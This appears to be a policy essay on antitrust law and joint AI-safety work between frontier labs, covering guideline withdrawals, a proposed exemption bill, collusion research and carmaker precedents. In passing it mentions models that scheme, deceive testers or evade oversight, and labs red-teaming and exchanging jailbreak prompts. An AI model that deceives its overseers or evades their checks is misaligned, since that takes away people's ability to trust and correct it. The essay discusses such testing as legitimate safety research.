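The FTC voted 3–2 on December 11, 2024 to withdraw the guidelines, and the Justice Department joined it. In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, the agencies gave several reasons: courts had decided many important cases since 2000, and the guidelines relied on older policy statements no longer in force, did not address new technologies such as AI, and risked creating "safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes".

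The agencies' argument that court decisions had made the guidelines wrong is weak. They cited *Alston*, *American Needle*, *Dagher* and *Deslandes*, among others, but did not explain how these cases had done so. The law firm Vinson & Elkins called the claim "debatable" in *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance*. *Dagher* gave joint ventures more freedom and *Deslandes* gave defendants more to prove, but neither changed how courts treat joint research. The agencies were right that no statute contains a 20 percent rule, but they decide which cases to bring and can tell companies in advance how they will choose.

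Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya defended the withdrawal as necessary because the guidance was out of date (Bedoya 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*). Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Ferguson argued that guidance helps businesses by "promoting transparency and predictability", and he objected to dropping a long-standing policy in an administration's last weeks. Holyoak warned that companies would be left "grasping in the dark". Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said in February 2026 that the earlier leadership had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment".

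The withdrawal did not change the law. The guidelines never bound courts, states or private plaintiffs, and the agencies had always kept some discretion. The three largest labs probably had too much market share to qualify for the guidelines' safety zone anyway. But the labs lost a public account of the agencies' thinking that a cautious company lawyer could cite when approving a project. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models six months after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal did not stop low-risk work.

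The agencies kept a 2014 policy on cybersecurity and still believe that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". A lab could rely on this policy to warn rivals that hackers are using a particular prompt to write malware. The policy would help less with a report that a model had deceived its testers, because that is not a cyber threat in the usual sense.

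### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. In its announcement, the FTC asked about joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labour agreements, among other subjects, but did not mention AI safety. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21.

In their comments, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and scholars at two other think tanks urged the agencies to issue guidance on AI security risks, according to Just Security. The Law Reform Institute, which is connected to Just Security's writers, did the same.

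Other comments concerned the safety zones. ITIF asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone. TechFreedom (2026), another think tank, called the old research zone "comparatively narrow, static, and under-theorized". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposed a 25 percent zone for research ventures, with a two-year grace period modelled on European rules. It also wanted safe harbours for sharing AI training data and information on cyber threats. Neither the 20 nor the 25 percent zone would cover a venture of the three largest labs. Those labs would gain more from a list of activities that the agencies consider safe whatever the companies' size, such as exchanging jailbreak prompts.

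The agencies had issued nothing on AI security when Just Security's article appeared in the summer. On November 17, specialists consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still saying they would like guidance.

### What officials have said

Only one prominent statement directly addresses research and information sharing. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff talked every day about how to keep America strong in AI without letting companies break the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration". He was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep punishing unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He declined to comment on the labs' joint effort against distillation. His remarks now carry less weight because Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward began directly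 overseeing the division in late June (Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*).

Later statements were harsher, but they concerned coordinated slowdowns in AI development. On September 15, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

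In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' requests as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them as requests for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Labs need not read the response as a threat against joint testing, but it suggests that officials will look for a commercial motive behind any joint project, which gives labs another reason to publish their results.

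### Whether existing law is good enough

People who want to keep the law as it is can cite the 2025 tests, which went ahead without an exemption and do not appear to have led to a lawsuit. The rule of reason favours defendants, and NCRPA notification can limit the damages if they lose. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks the labs are freer to do joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own plan for structuring safety talks. One of the Chamber's specialists would rather have the government regulate frontier models before release than trust their developers with an exemption.

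This case is strong for tests of public models but weaker for tests of unreleased ones, because the labs have little experience with those to cite.

Guidance could make company lawyers less cautious about contact between labs. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, the labs' lawyers were unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary researchers. A lawyer who could cite a clear statement from the agencies might approve a call between two safety teams in minutes. Most of the Chamber's specialists opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One preferred guidance because the agencies can easily change it as the technology develops, though this also means that labs can't count on it lasting, since the agencies can withdraw it as they did in 2024.

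A lab can also ask either agency whether it expects to object to a specific plan. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter and the FTC with an advisory opinion. Just Security says an answer often takes months. That is too slow for a researcher who has just found a dangerous fault, but two labs planning a year of joint red-teaming could wait that long.

Supporters of legislation reply that no agency can stop a customer or a state from suing. The consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported, did not need an agency's permission. Congress faced the same problem with cybersecurity. The agencies issued a policy in April 2014, but companies remained unsure of the law, and in December 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Just Security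 concedes that the exemption may not have legalized much more conduct, but argues that it made the law far clearer.

Much of the evidence that antitrust law deters joint safety work comes from the labs and from supporters of the bill. Just Security relies partly on off-the-record remarks by lab employees, who say their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central obstacle. The employees may well be right, but a lab that wants to keep its next model secret also has a reason to blame the law. For joint research, the agencies could remove most of the uncertainty with a short policy statement like the one on cybersecurity, and Congress could then see whether the labs collaborated more. The case for legislation is stronger when labs want to go beyond research, for example by jointly cutting off a customer they suspect of distillation.

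### The bill before Congress

The exemption proposed by Senators Schiff and Banks is now a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senator Schiff's office argues in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) that legal uncertainty discourages competitors from working together on "threat assessments, testing, or safeguards".

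The bill would let companies exchange information and "assistance", including staff, software and hardware, to test for or reduce six kinds of AI security risk. Besides weapons, foreign copying and loss of control, the list covers threats to critical infrastructure, AI that improves itself dangerously, and models open to unauthorised access. Labs could lend each other red-teamers or chips for this purpose. Unlike the NCRPA, the bill would make the protected conduct lawful. It requires no contract, and for joint research it requires no notice to the government. (A separate provision covers agreed delays, for which companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance.)

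The exemption would have covered only part of the 2025 exercise. Anthropic's tests of whether models would help with bioweapons fit the list of risks, and OpenAI's scheming tests probably do too, since a scheming model may evade oversight, but tests for hallucination and sycophancy do not fit. The labs must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the work serving other ends, so a lab that wanted the exemption would be wise to run its hallucination tests as a separate project.

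The labs would have to prove their good faith and their purpose in court. A lab that receives information must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If Anthropic's staff learned of a weakness in an OpenAI model and told their own sales team, Anthropic could lose the exemption. The protection for joint research does not cover price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The Attorney General could also seek an order to stop a project that seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by spreading instructions for a weapon.

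Members of both parties introduced the bill in the Senate and the House on July 23, 2026, the only action that AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists. In June, Representative Bob Latta had offered similar text as an amendment to another bill (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). No version appears to have become law by early December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

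## Separating safety research from capabilities research

Labs would often find it hard to show the "exclusive purpose" that the bill before Congress requires, because few research methods serve a single purpose. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, and labs compete largely on usefulness. A joint safety project can therefore unintentionally become capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable or cheaper.

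Antitrust law does not ban joint capabilities research. If two labs set up a venture to design a better model, a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. But the venture would be much harder to defend than joint safety research, because the labs would be cooperating on the main thing they compete over. Customers could argue that they would otherwise have had two competing designs to choose from.

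### Techniques that serve both purposes

Training on human feedback began as joint safety research between OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for a way to teach a program a goal that nobody could write down exactly. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used those predictions to train the first. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

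OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models also made up facts less often. ChatGPT, which came out that November, used much the same method. Because the two labs had published their 2017 paper, every developer could use the idea. If they had kept it secret between themselves in the name of safety, they would have controlled one of the most valuable techniques in the industry.

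Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to deception, flattery and unsafe computer code. Developers might use such patterns to detect when a model is concealing information.

Safety research can also help engineers design better models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that notice a repeated sequence and continue it. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test of this ability to find out what alternatives to the standard model design lacked. Their paper, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, describes a resulting hybrid that generated text 2.4 times as fast as a standard model. This was ordinary scientific progress, because Anthropic had published its work. But if two labs made such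 a discovery together and kept it private, they would share a commercial advantage.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could do serious harm. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested Gemini models on persuasion, hacking, spreading copies of themselves and reasoning about their own situation. It found no strong dangerous capabilities, but it did find early warning signs. Such a test does not itself improve a model, but developers can work to raise their models' scores on it. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, partly to track the risk of models acting on their own. Developers soon advertised their scores on it. Tests of whether a model can do AI research have the same problem, because labs that worry about this ability also want to sell it.

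Automated red-teaming uses one model to attack another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) used a model to write test questions for a chatbot and a third program to grade the replies, and found tens of thousands of offensive answers. Anthropic used Claude-based agents in a similar way in the 2025 exercise with OpenAI. Developers can then train a model on its failures. But the same cycle of hard questions, automatic grading and retraining works for any skill that a program can grade. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) introduced a method for finding harmful answers and also used it to find questions that a model answered wrongly.

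Some of these techniques carry more antitrust risk than others. Two labs that jointly improve training on human feedback are working directly on their products. Attack prompts are much safer to share because their main use is to find faults. An evaluation also does little to improve the other lab's model, but it may reveal more about that lab's plans than anything else the two exchange.

### Where to draw the line

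Suppose Lab A tests Lab B's unreleased model for hacking ability. Without help, the model completes a task that Lab A's best model cannot begin. Lab A now knows that it is far behind, and it may rush its next model or give up on selling security software. If Lab B has tested Lab A's model too, it knows that it can launch later or charge more. The tests remove the uncertainty about each other's models that makes the labs compete harder.

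A rule based on the researchers' purpose would allow this exchange, since both labs wanted to find a danger. But labs can easily claim a safety purpose. *Safety Haven* (Duus, 2024), a student paper that proposes antitrust protection for safety research, defines it as any research that contributes to safe and beneficial AI, which would include making a medical model more accurate. Purpose still matters in court, because a judge who finds emails about slowing down a rival will doubt the labs' other claims.

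Another rule would classify research by its result's main effect. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure this by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. It found that more capable models scored better on many of the tests, and proposed that safety research should aim at improvements that do not come automatically with greater ability. That is a sensible way to choose projects, but the main effect is a poor legal test because it may take years to appear. In 2017 nobody could have shown a judge what human feedback would do for chatbots. The rule would also allow the report on Lab B's model, because the report improves neither lab's model.

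A rule based on information depends on what each lab learns about the other and whether it needs that information for the safety work. Of these rules, only this one addresses the problem with the report, which is that Lab B needs the full results to fix its model but Lab A's managers do not need them. The rule also allows the incident reports and shared safety benchmarks that Hua and Belfield think can benefit all developers. Its weakness is that it does not cover joint invention. If the labs develop a better training method together, they have stopped competing on that method even though neither has revealed a secret.

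Publication deals with joint invention fairly well, because competitors can use the method too and customers can see what the labs did. But some results, such as working instructions for making a weapon, should not be published. Publication can also come too late. If Lab A reads about Lab B's model in June and the public reads about it in December, Lab A has had six months to adjust its plans.

The table applies each rule to three cases.

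| Rule | Report that a rival is far ahead | Joint training method that makes models safer and more useful | Prompts that extract weapon instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Main effect | Allows it | Unclear for years | Allows it |
| Information | Limits who sees it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Publication | Allows it if the public sees it at the same time | Allows it if the labs publish the method | Forbids it |

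The information rule fits antitrust law best, because a plaintiff has to prove harm to competition, and what the labs learn about each other is a likely source of that harm. Labs could combine the rule with a promise to publish any general method they develop together, unless publication would be dangerous. They would then need to argue about purpose and effect only in the few cases where they want to keep a method private.

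### How spillover harms competition

Spillover can happen even if nobody discusses prices or launches. A lab that receives a rival's model for testing in March can guess that the launch will come in spring or early summer. A request in May for more testing time suggests a delay. If the tester knows no competing model will appear before autumn, it has less reason to hurry or cut prices.

Testers can also learn about a lab's computing power and training methods. The speed of a model's answers gives some idea of what it costs to run, and the number of chips a lab can spare for tests suggests how many it has. A tester with permission to retrain the model could take training ideas back to a team that builds competing models.

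Regular contact creates another danger. Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022), quotes the economist Stephen Martin's view that firms working closely on research might extend the coordination "onto other spheres". One of Sovinsky's examples is a price-fixing cartel of computer memory makers that had taken part in various research ventures. Samsung, Hynix, Elpida and Infineon pleaded guilty and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron, another member, escaped criminal fines by seeking amnesty. The case does not prove that the ventures led to the price fixing, because competitors have many other chances to meet.

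A valuable venture also gives its members leverage over each other. Cartels tend to break down because each member can gain by secretly cutting its price. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) describes economic models in which a research venture prevents this by giving every member something valuable to lose. If Lab B has come to depend on Lab A's red-teamers, Lab A could respond to a price cut by ending the project. Lab A would not need to state this threat. Sovinsky, however, cites a model in which firms that develop a product together find it harder to collude.

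### Evidence from earlier research ventures

Sovinsky tested for collusion indirectly, using a change in the Justice Department's treatment of cartel members who confess. The department had long offered leniency to companies that reported their own cartels, but in 1993 it made amnesty automatic for the first company to confess if no investigation had begun. In 1994 it let individual employees seek leniency for themselves. These changes made cartels riskier but did not affect the benefits of honest research. If companies became less willing to join research ventures afterwards, some had probably been joining to collude.

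Using data on joint ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, Sovinsky found that the probability of joining one fell after the reform by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. In most of the markets studied, the fall was larger for ventures whose members held more of the market. When Sovinsky repeated the analysis with a different year for the reform, the effect disappeared, except for a drop of about 2 percent in one broadly defined telecommunications market.

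These percentages overstate the strength of the evidence. The averages leave out results that were not statistically significant, and the oil results were often too weak to rely on. A company's probability of joining any particular venture was also low to begin with. In the broadest computer market, it was about 1 percent, and the reform reduced it by about 0.3 percentage points. When Sovinsky pooled all industries, the fall was only 1.5 to 4 percent.

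The reform also affected every industry within about a year, so another event in the mid-1990s could explain part of the fall. In the broadest computer market, Sovinsky found about the same fall when looking only at ventures between competitors, where collusion should have made it larger. On the other hand, Congress extended the NCRPA to joint production in 1993, which should have made ventures more popular.

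*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* has several versions, which are not separate pieces of evidence. Goeree and Helland published one under the same title in 2009, when Sovinsky used the name Goeree. A 2019 version gave the average fall as 30 percent.

Duso and colleagues also relied on filings under the Act, but they started with the 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 and followed their members' market shares. Members should gain market share if a venture helps them produce more cheaply, but lose some to outsiders if it helps them collude, because they would hold back output to raise prices. The study compared members with non-members, allowing for research spending, patents and earlier market share.

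| Type of cooperation | Change in a member's market share over three years |
|---|---|
| Ventures without direct competitors | Up 3.4 percentage points |
| Ventures with direct competitors, on average | Down 0.2 points, not statistically significant |
| Small networks of competitors | Up 0.4 points, not statistically significant |
| Medium networks of competitors | Down 0.9 points, weakly significant |
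| Large networks of competitors | Down 2.8 points |

A company's "network" here means all the competitors it meets across its ventures. The losses became significant once a company was linked to more than about 18 percent of its direct competitors, and 198 of the 678 firms in ventures with competitors passed that point. Large projects can also fail because they are hard to manage, in which case members would lose market share without any collusion. Duso and colleagues checked for this by examining large networks of companies that did not compete. Those companies gained market share, so management problems probably don't explain the losses.

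Neither study has data on prices or an actual agreement, and neither can identify which ventures were collusive. But their methods are quite different, and both point to large groups of competitors as the main danger. Suetens's 2008 laboratory experiment, which both studies cite, also found that research cooperation made price collusion easier.

The results apply only partly to AI. The 18 percent threshold is almost useless for frontier labs because there are so few of them, whereas a typical industry in the study had 34 companies. If there are five frontier labs, each has four competitors, so working with just one links it to 25 percent of them. It would be unreasonable to conclude that any two labs that test each other's models are likely to collude.

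AI models are also harder to cartelize than memory chips. Memory chips are nearly interchangeable, so their makers can easily agree on a price and check that everyone is charging it. AI models differ in quality and change every few months, which makes cheating harder to detect. The studies mostly cover ventures that aimed to develop or make products more cheaply. Neither study examined safety testing on its own or measured whether safeguards worked.

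The idea of a network is more useful than the threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, have discussed safety directly with one another and plan to launch a standards body together. A lawyer who reviews each project separately could approve them all and overlook how often the same people meet. The labs should keep a single list of their joint projects and the staff who attend.

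### Safeguards against spillover

Labs can do most of the policing themselves.

| Safeguard | What the labs do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | List the tests in the contract and refuse other work | "AI safety research" excludes almost nothing |
| Separate teams | Choose testers who do not train models, set prices or plan launches | The best testers may be people who train models |
| Filtering | Limit who receives the detailed results | The testers still remember them |
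| Lawyers at meetings | Approve the agenda and stop talk of launches or prices | Too slow for an urgent warning |
| Records | Log who met, what they discussed and which files they exchanged | Plaintiffs can demand the logs |

A clear, narrow scope, such as "tests of whether the model gives instructions for biological weapons," gives a researcher an easy reason to refuse questions outside it.

Filtering would solve much of the problem with the report on Lab B's model. Lab A's testers could send the full transcripts to Lab B and tell their own managers only that they had finished. If the model crossed a danger level that both labs had set in advance, the testers could tell a small security group at Lab A, so that it could prepare its defences. An outside evaluator could do the filtering, although information can also leak through evaluators. The lab that owns the model must still receive the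 unfiltered results, because it cannot fix a fault if it learns only whether the model passed or failed.

Separate safety and capabilities teams are harder to maintain in AI than in many industries, because safety researchers often need to understand how a model was trained. A lab could staff joint research with people who have recently left model training and keep them from returning to it for a few months, though they may fall behind in their field as a result. Labs can skip most of these precautions when testing public models.

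Lawyers are most useful when executives meet, because executives decide on launches and prices. Lawyers do not need to attend every technical call. The labs should keep logs of their meetings even though a plaintiff could obtain them, because a dated note that a meeting covered only jailbreaks is much better evidence than an executive's memory three years later.

### The General Motors–Toyota order

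When the government doubts that companies will police themselves, it can ask them to accept a consent order, a settlement that an agency or court can enforce. The best-known example for a joint venture involved General Motors and Toyota. In February 1983 the two companies, then the world's largest and third-largest carmakers, announced a plan to build about 200,000 small cars a year at a closed Chevrolet plant near San Francisco, according to Time's *The GM-Toyota deal rolls on*.

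General Motors said it mainly wanted to learn from Toyota, and FTC investigators concluded that no other Japanese carmaker could teach it nearly as much. But the two companies competed directly in the American subcompact market, where Toyota had 16 percent of sales and General Motors 14 percent, behind Ford's 19 percent. Chrysler's head, Lee Iacocca, warned that daily meetings about the joint car would lead to discussions of prices, other products and research, as Nader reported in *Iacocca Warns Public of Danger in GM-Toyota Deal*.

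The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) provisionally accepted a settlement with General Motors and Toyota by three votes to two on December 22, 1983 (*In the Matter of General Motors Corporation and Toyota Motor Corporation*, 1983). It limited production to 200,000 cars a year for 12 years and restricted the exchange of information that could harm competition (The Christian Science Monitor, *FTC puts new conditions on GM-Toyota venture*, 1983). The FTC gave final approval on April 11, 1984, after 60 days of public comment (Toyota, 1984).

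Michael Pertschuk, one of the two dissenters, thought the order was nearly worthless. In the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pertschuk* (1983), he complained that it merely required the companies to follow "the precise terms of their illegal agreement". General Motors' chairman had told a newspaper that the order repeated what the companies had already promised. Pertschuk also found it ironic that the FTC, fearing the two companies would restrict output, capped the output of their venture.

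Pertschuk was right about the cap, which limited how much the venture could add to the supply of small cars. But he undervalued the restrictions on information, because a company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties. A private promise between two partners is weaker, since both may be happy to ignore it.

Patricia Bailey, the other dissenter, saw a subtler problem in how the companies would price the joint car. They would negotiate its price for the first year and then adjust it by a formula tied to the prices of other cars. One of Toyota's own lawyers had warned that this could produce "lockstep" pricing. A ban on conversations would not have prevented that, because the formula would coordinate prices without them.

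Labs cannot assume that antitrust enforcers will ignore an exchange of information because it concerns safety. The government's case against American carmakers over smog-control technology, which protects the public, led to a consent decree that barred them from sharing confidential information about the technology, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

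The General Motors–Toyota order is only a rough model for AI. It dealt with a factory, where the partners had to agree on how many cars to build and what to charge. Labs can test each other's models without agreeing on output or prices. They could copy the order's time limit and restrictions on information but leave out anything like its production cap, because limiting how many models they release would create the harm the order was supposed to prevent. They should also check their contracts for formulas like the one that worried Bailey. For example, if the labs split the cost of a joint testing programme in proportion to their sales, each lab could calculate from its bill how much the others had sold.

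## Whether pooled research weakens competition on safety

A joint safety project can weaken competition even if the labs share no prices or launch dates, because labs may compete on safety. Suppose Lab A could win hospital customers from Lab B by inventing a safeguard that stops its model from leaking patients' records. If the labs have agreed to share every safeguard immediately, Lab B gets this one too, and the hospitals have no reason to switch. Expecting this, Lab A may never fund the work. Both labs would then offer the same protection, but less of it than competition would have produced.

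The argument for pooling is that a lab working alone does too little research, because it pays the whole cost and keeps only part of the benefit. Lab B can often copy Lab A's safeguard, for example by reading Lab A's paper. If the labs fund the work together, neither has to worry that the other will benefit for free. Which argument is stronger depends largely on how much of the benefit reaches the rival.

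### When joint research raises effort

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, models joint research in a simple market where two firms sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do to lower its production costs, and then chooses how much to sell. In a joint venture, the firms set their research levels together to maximise combined profit, but they still compete for customers afterwards.

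The model uses these symbols:

- *a* is the price at which nobody would buy the product, and *b* is how fast the price falls as the firms sell more.
- *A* is the cost of making one unit before any research, so *a* − *A* shows how profitable the market could be.
- *x* is each firm's research effort, measured by how much it cuts that firm's own unit cost.
- β is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rival for free, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
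- γ is how quickly research becomes expensive. An effort of *x* costs γ*x*²/2.

If the firms decide separately, each one's effort is

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they decide together, it is

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

If *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and γ = 2, then at β = 0.2 the first formula gives 18/6.84, or about 2.63, and the second gives 12/7.56, or about 1.59.

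| Share reaching the rival (β) | Effort per firm, deciding separately | Effort per firm, deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 |

Joint research therefore raises effort only when β is above one half. Under the joint decision, customers pay about 0.84 more for the product at β = 0.2 and about 1.64 less at β = 0.8.

The threshold is one half because one firm's research affects its rival in two ways. It gives the rival a share β of the cost saving, but it also makes the first firm a tougher competitor. In this model, the rival's sales change in proportion to 2β − 1, which is negative when β is below one half. Firms that decide on research together take this effect into account, which they would ignore if they decided separately, so they do less research when it would hurt their partner and more when it would help.

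The venture in the model changes who decides on research but does not change β. Real ventures usually also share their results, which pushes β towards 1. If two firms that started at β = 0.2 share everything and set their research budgets together, each firm's effort rises from 2.63 to 4.00. But if they share everything and still set their budgets separately, each firm's effort falls to 1.43, because each hopes the other will do the research. Their costs then fall by slightly less than they would have at β = 0.2.

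AI labs have so far mostly exchanged safety findings rather than funded research together, which may weaken each lab's incentive to pay for work whose results it could get from the others. This risk is small for a list of jailbreak prompts that a lab would have collected anyway. It is greater for expensive work, such as a new way to detect deception, so an agreement to share those results should also specify how much each lab will contribute.

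There is no good estimate of β for AI safety research. It is probably high for published training methods and for attack prompts that work on several models, and lower for a filter that a lab has tuned to its own model with private data. The threshold is below one half if customers see the two products as different, because one firm's improvement then takes fewer sales from the other. The threshold stays at one half with five identical firms instead of two if all five join.

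The model also assumes that research always works and that firms do it only once. Safety researchers often don't know which approach will succeed, so a venture that raises spending but backs a single method could still leave customers worse off. Evidence from real consortia is mixed. Members of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, appear to have spent less on research than they otherwise would have.

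### When the research protects outsiders

The model of competition on safety fits a safeguard for patients' records fairly well, because a hospital will pay more for a product that has one. It fits less well for a safeguard that stops an AI system from helping someone make a virus, because that safeguard mostly protects people who never bought the system.

If customers will pay for only a quarter of what a safeguard is worth, then with the same numbers and β = 0.8, effort falls from 1.75 to about 0.34 when the labs decide separately, and from 3.13 to about 0.51 when they decide together. Joint research still produces more effort, but not enough to offset the drop in what customers will pay. If customers will pay nothing, a lab that cares only about profit does no such research, alone or with a partner. A joint venture therefore has little competition to weaken on safety that customers won't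 pay much for, but it will also produce little of that safety unless the labs have some reason besides sales to work on it.

Fear of a shared disaster could make joint research more attractive to competing labs. If an accident at Lab A would lead customers to distrust every AI model, Lab A's safety research protects Lab B even if Lab B never learns how that research works.

Once one lab proves that a safeguard works, a regulator can require every lab to install it at its own expense. Labs that make decisions together will consider the cost to all of them, and they may prefer that nobody proves the safeguard works. The US government accused the car industry of something very similar.

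### The automobile smog case

In the early 1950s, scientists found that cars were a main cause of smog. On July 1, 1955, the American carmakers signed an agreement to license their pollution-control patents to each other and exchange all their technical data through a trade association committee. They also agreed that none would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public without the others' consent, according to Judge Manuel Real's account in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

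The federal government had encouraged the automakers to work together, but in January 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used that cooperation to delay pollution controls. It named General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association as defendants, and listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. The alleged conspiracy ran from 1953 to 1969, according to Pop History Dig, a popular history site.

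TIME reported the government's main accusations that month. One was that the companies had agreed to delay installing a simple device that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The device cost the buyer $5 to $10, and the companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on, a year later than the government said they could have. The government also said that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies added the controls only after outside firms had developed similar devices. It also accused the companies of jointly limiting what they would pay outsiders for patents.

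The carmakers denied all the charges, which Chrysler said would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government wanted. Supporters of an AI exemption make much the same argument today.

The court noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) that a grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The civil case was settled after eight months of negotiation. States, cities and counties objected because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability that they could use in their own suits for treble damages. The carmakers refused to settle on those terms. In October 1969 the judge approved the decree without an admission, but he arranged for private plaintiffs to subpoena the grand jury's evidence if they had good cause. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed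 the judgment the following March.

The 1969 decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about their emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with a later order by Judge Jesse Curtis (Curtis 1981, in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*). In 1981, the Justice Department and the carmakers tried to relax the decree. A consumer group objected, and Curtis made the department and the carmakers start again with a public explanation and a chance for comment.

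The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) barred the carmakers from agreeing to limit the development or sale of pollution controls, to delay installing them, or to restrict each company's choice of installation dates. It let them file joint statements with regulators but barred them from agreeing not to file separate ones. They had to license the older patents from their 1955 agreement free of charge, and their association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency many of its technical reports. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. The judgment expired after five years.

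The 1982 version has no general ban on exchanging confidential technology, and it expressly allows lawful joint research. By then the government was apparently less worried about carmakers working together than about them agreeing on when to use the results. Two years later, Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

No court ever decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. In private suits, many states and cities asked for an order making the companies fit pollution controls to cars already on the road, at the companies' expense. Judge Real dismissed 34 cases in 1973, even though he assumed for the sake of argument that there had been "some agreement to delay". He reasoned that antitrust law exists to restore competition, and that the plaintiffs really wanted clean air.

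Under Judge Real's ruling, a bystander hurt because AI labs agreed to delay a safeguard would probably have to sue under a law other than antitrust. The Justice Department could still bring an antitrust case, as it did against the carmakers, because rivals who agree to hold back a product feature are restricting competition.

Labs can still learn from the accusations, even though nobody proved them.

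| What the carmakers allegedly did | What labs might do | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Announced and offered devices only with everyone's consent | Require partners' approval before a lab announces or installs a safeguard | Each lab announces and installs what it wants |
| Agreed on when to install devices | Switch on a new safeguard on the same date | Each lab sets its own date |
| Limited what they would pay for outside patents | Agree on what to pay a startup for safety software | Each lab negotiates alone |
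| Told regulators together that a control was impossible | Tell regulators together that a safety test is impossible | Each lab stays free to disagree in public |

The consent rule is the most dangerous of these because it gives the slowest member a veto. A lab with a cheap fix would have to wait for a partner that had none. The rule would also be hard to defend as an ancillary restraint, since labs can develop a safeguard together without agreeing on when each will use it.

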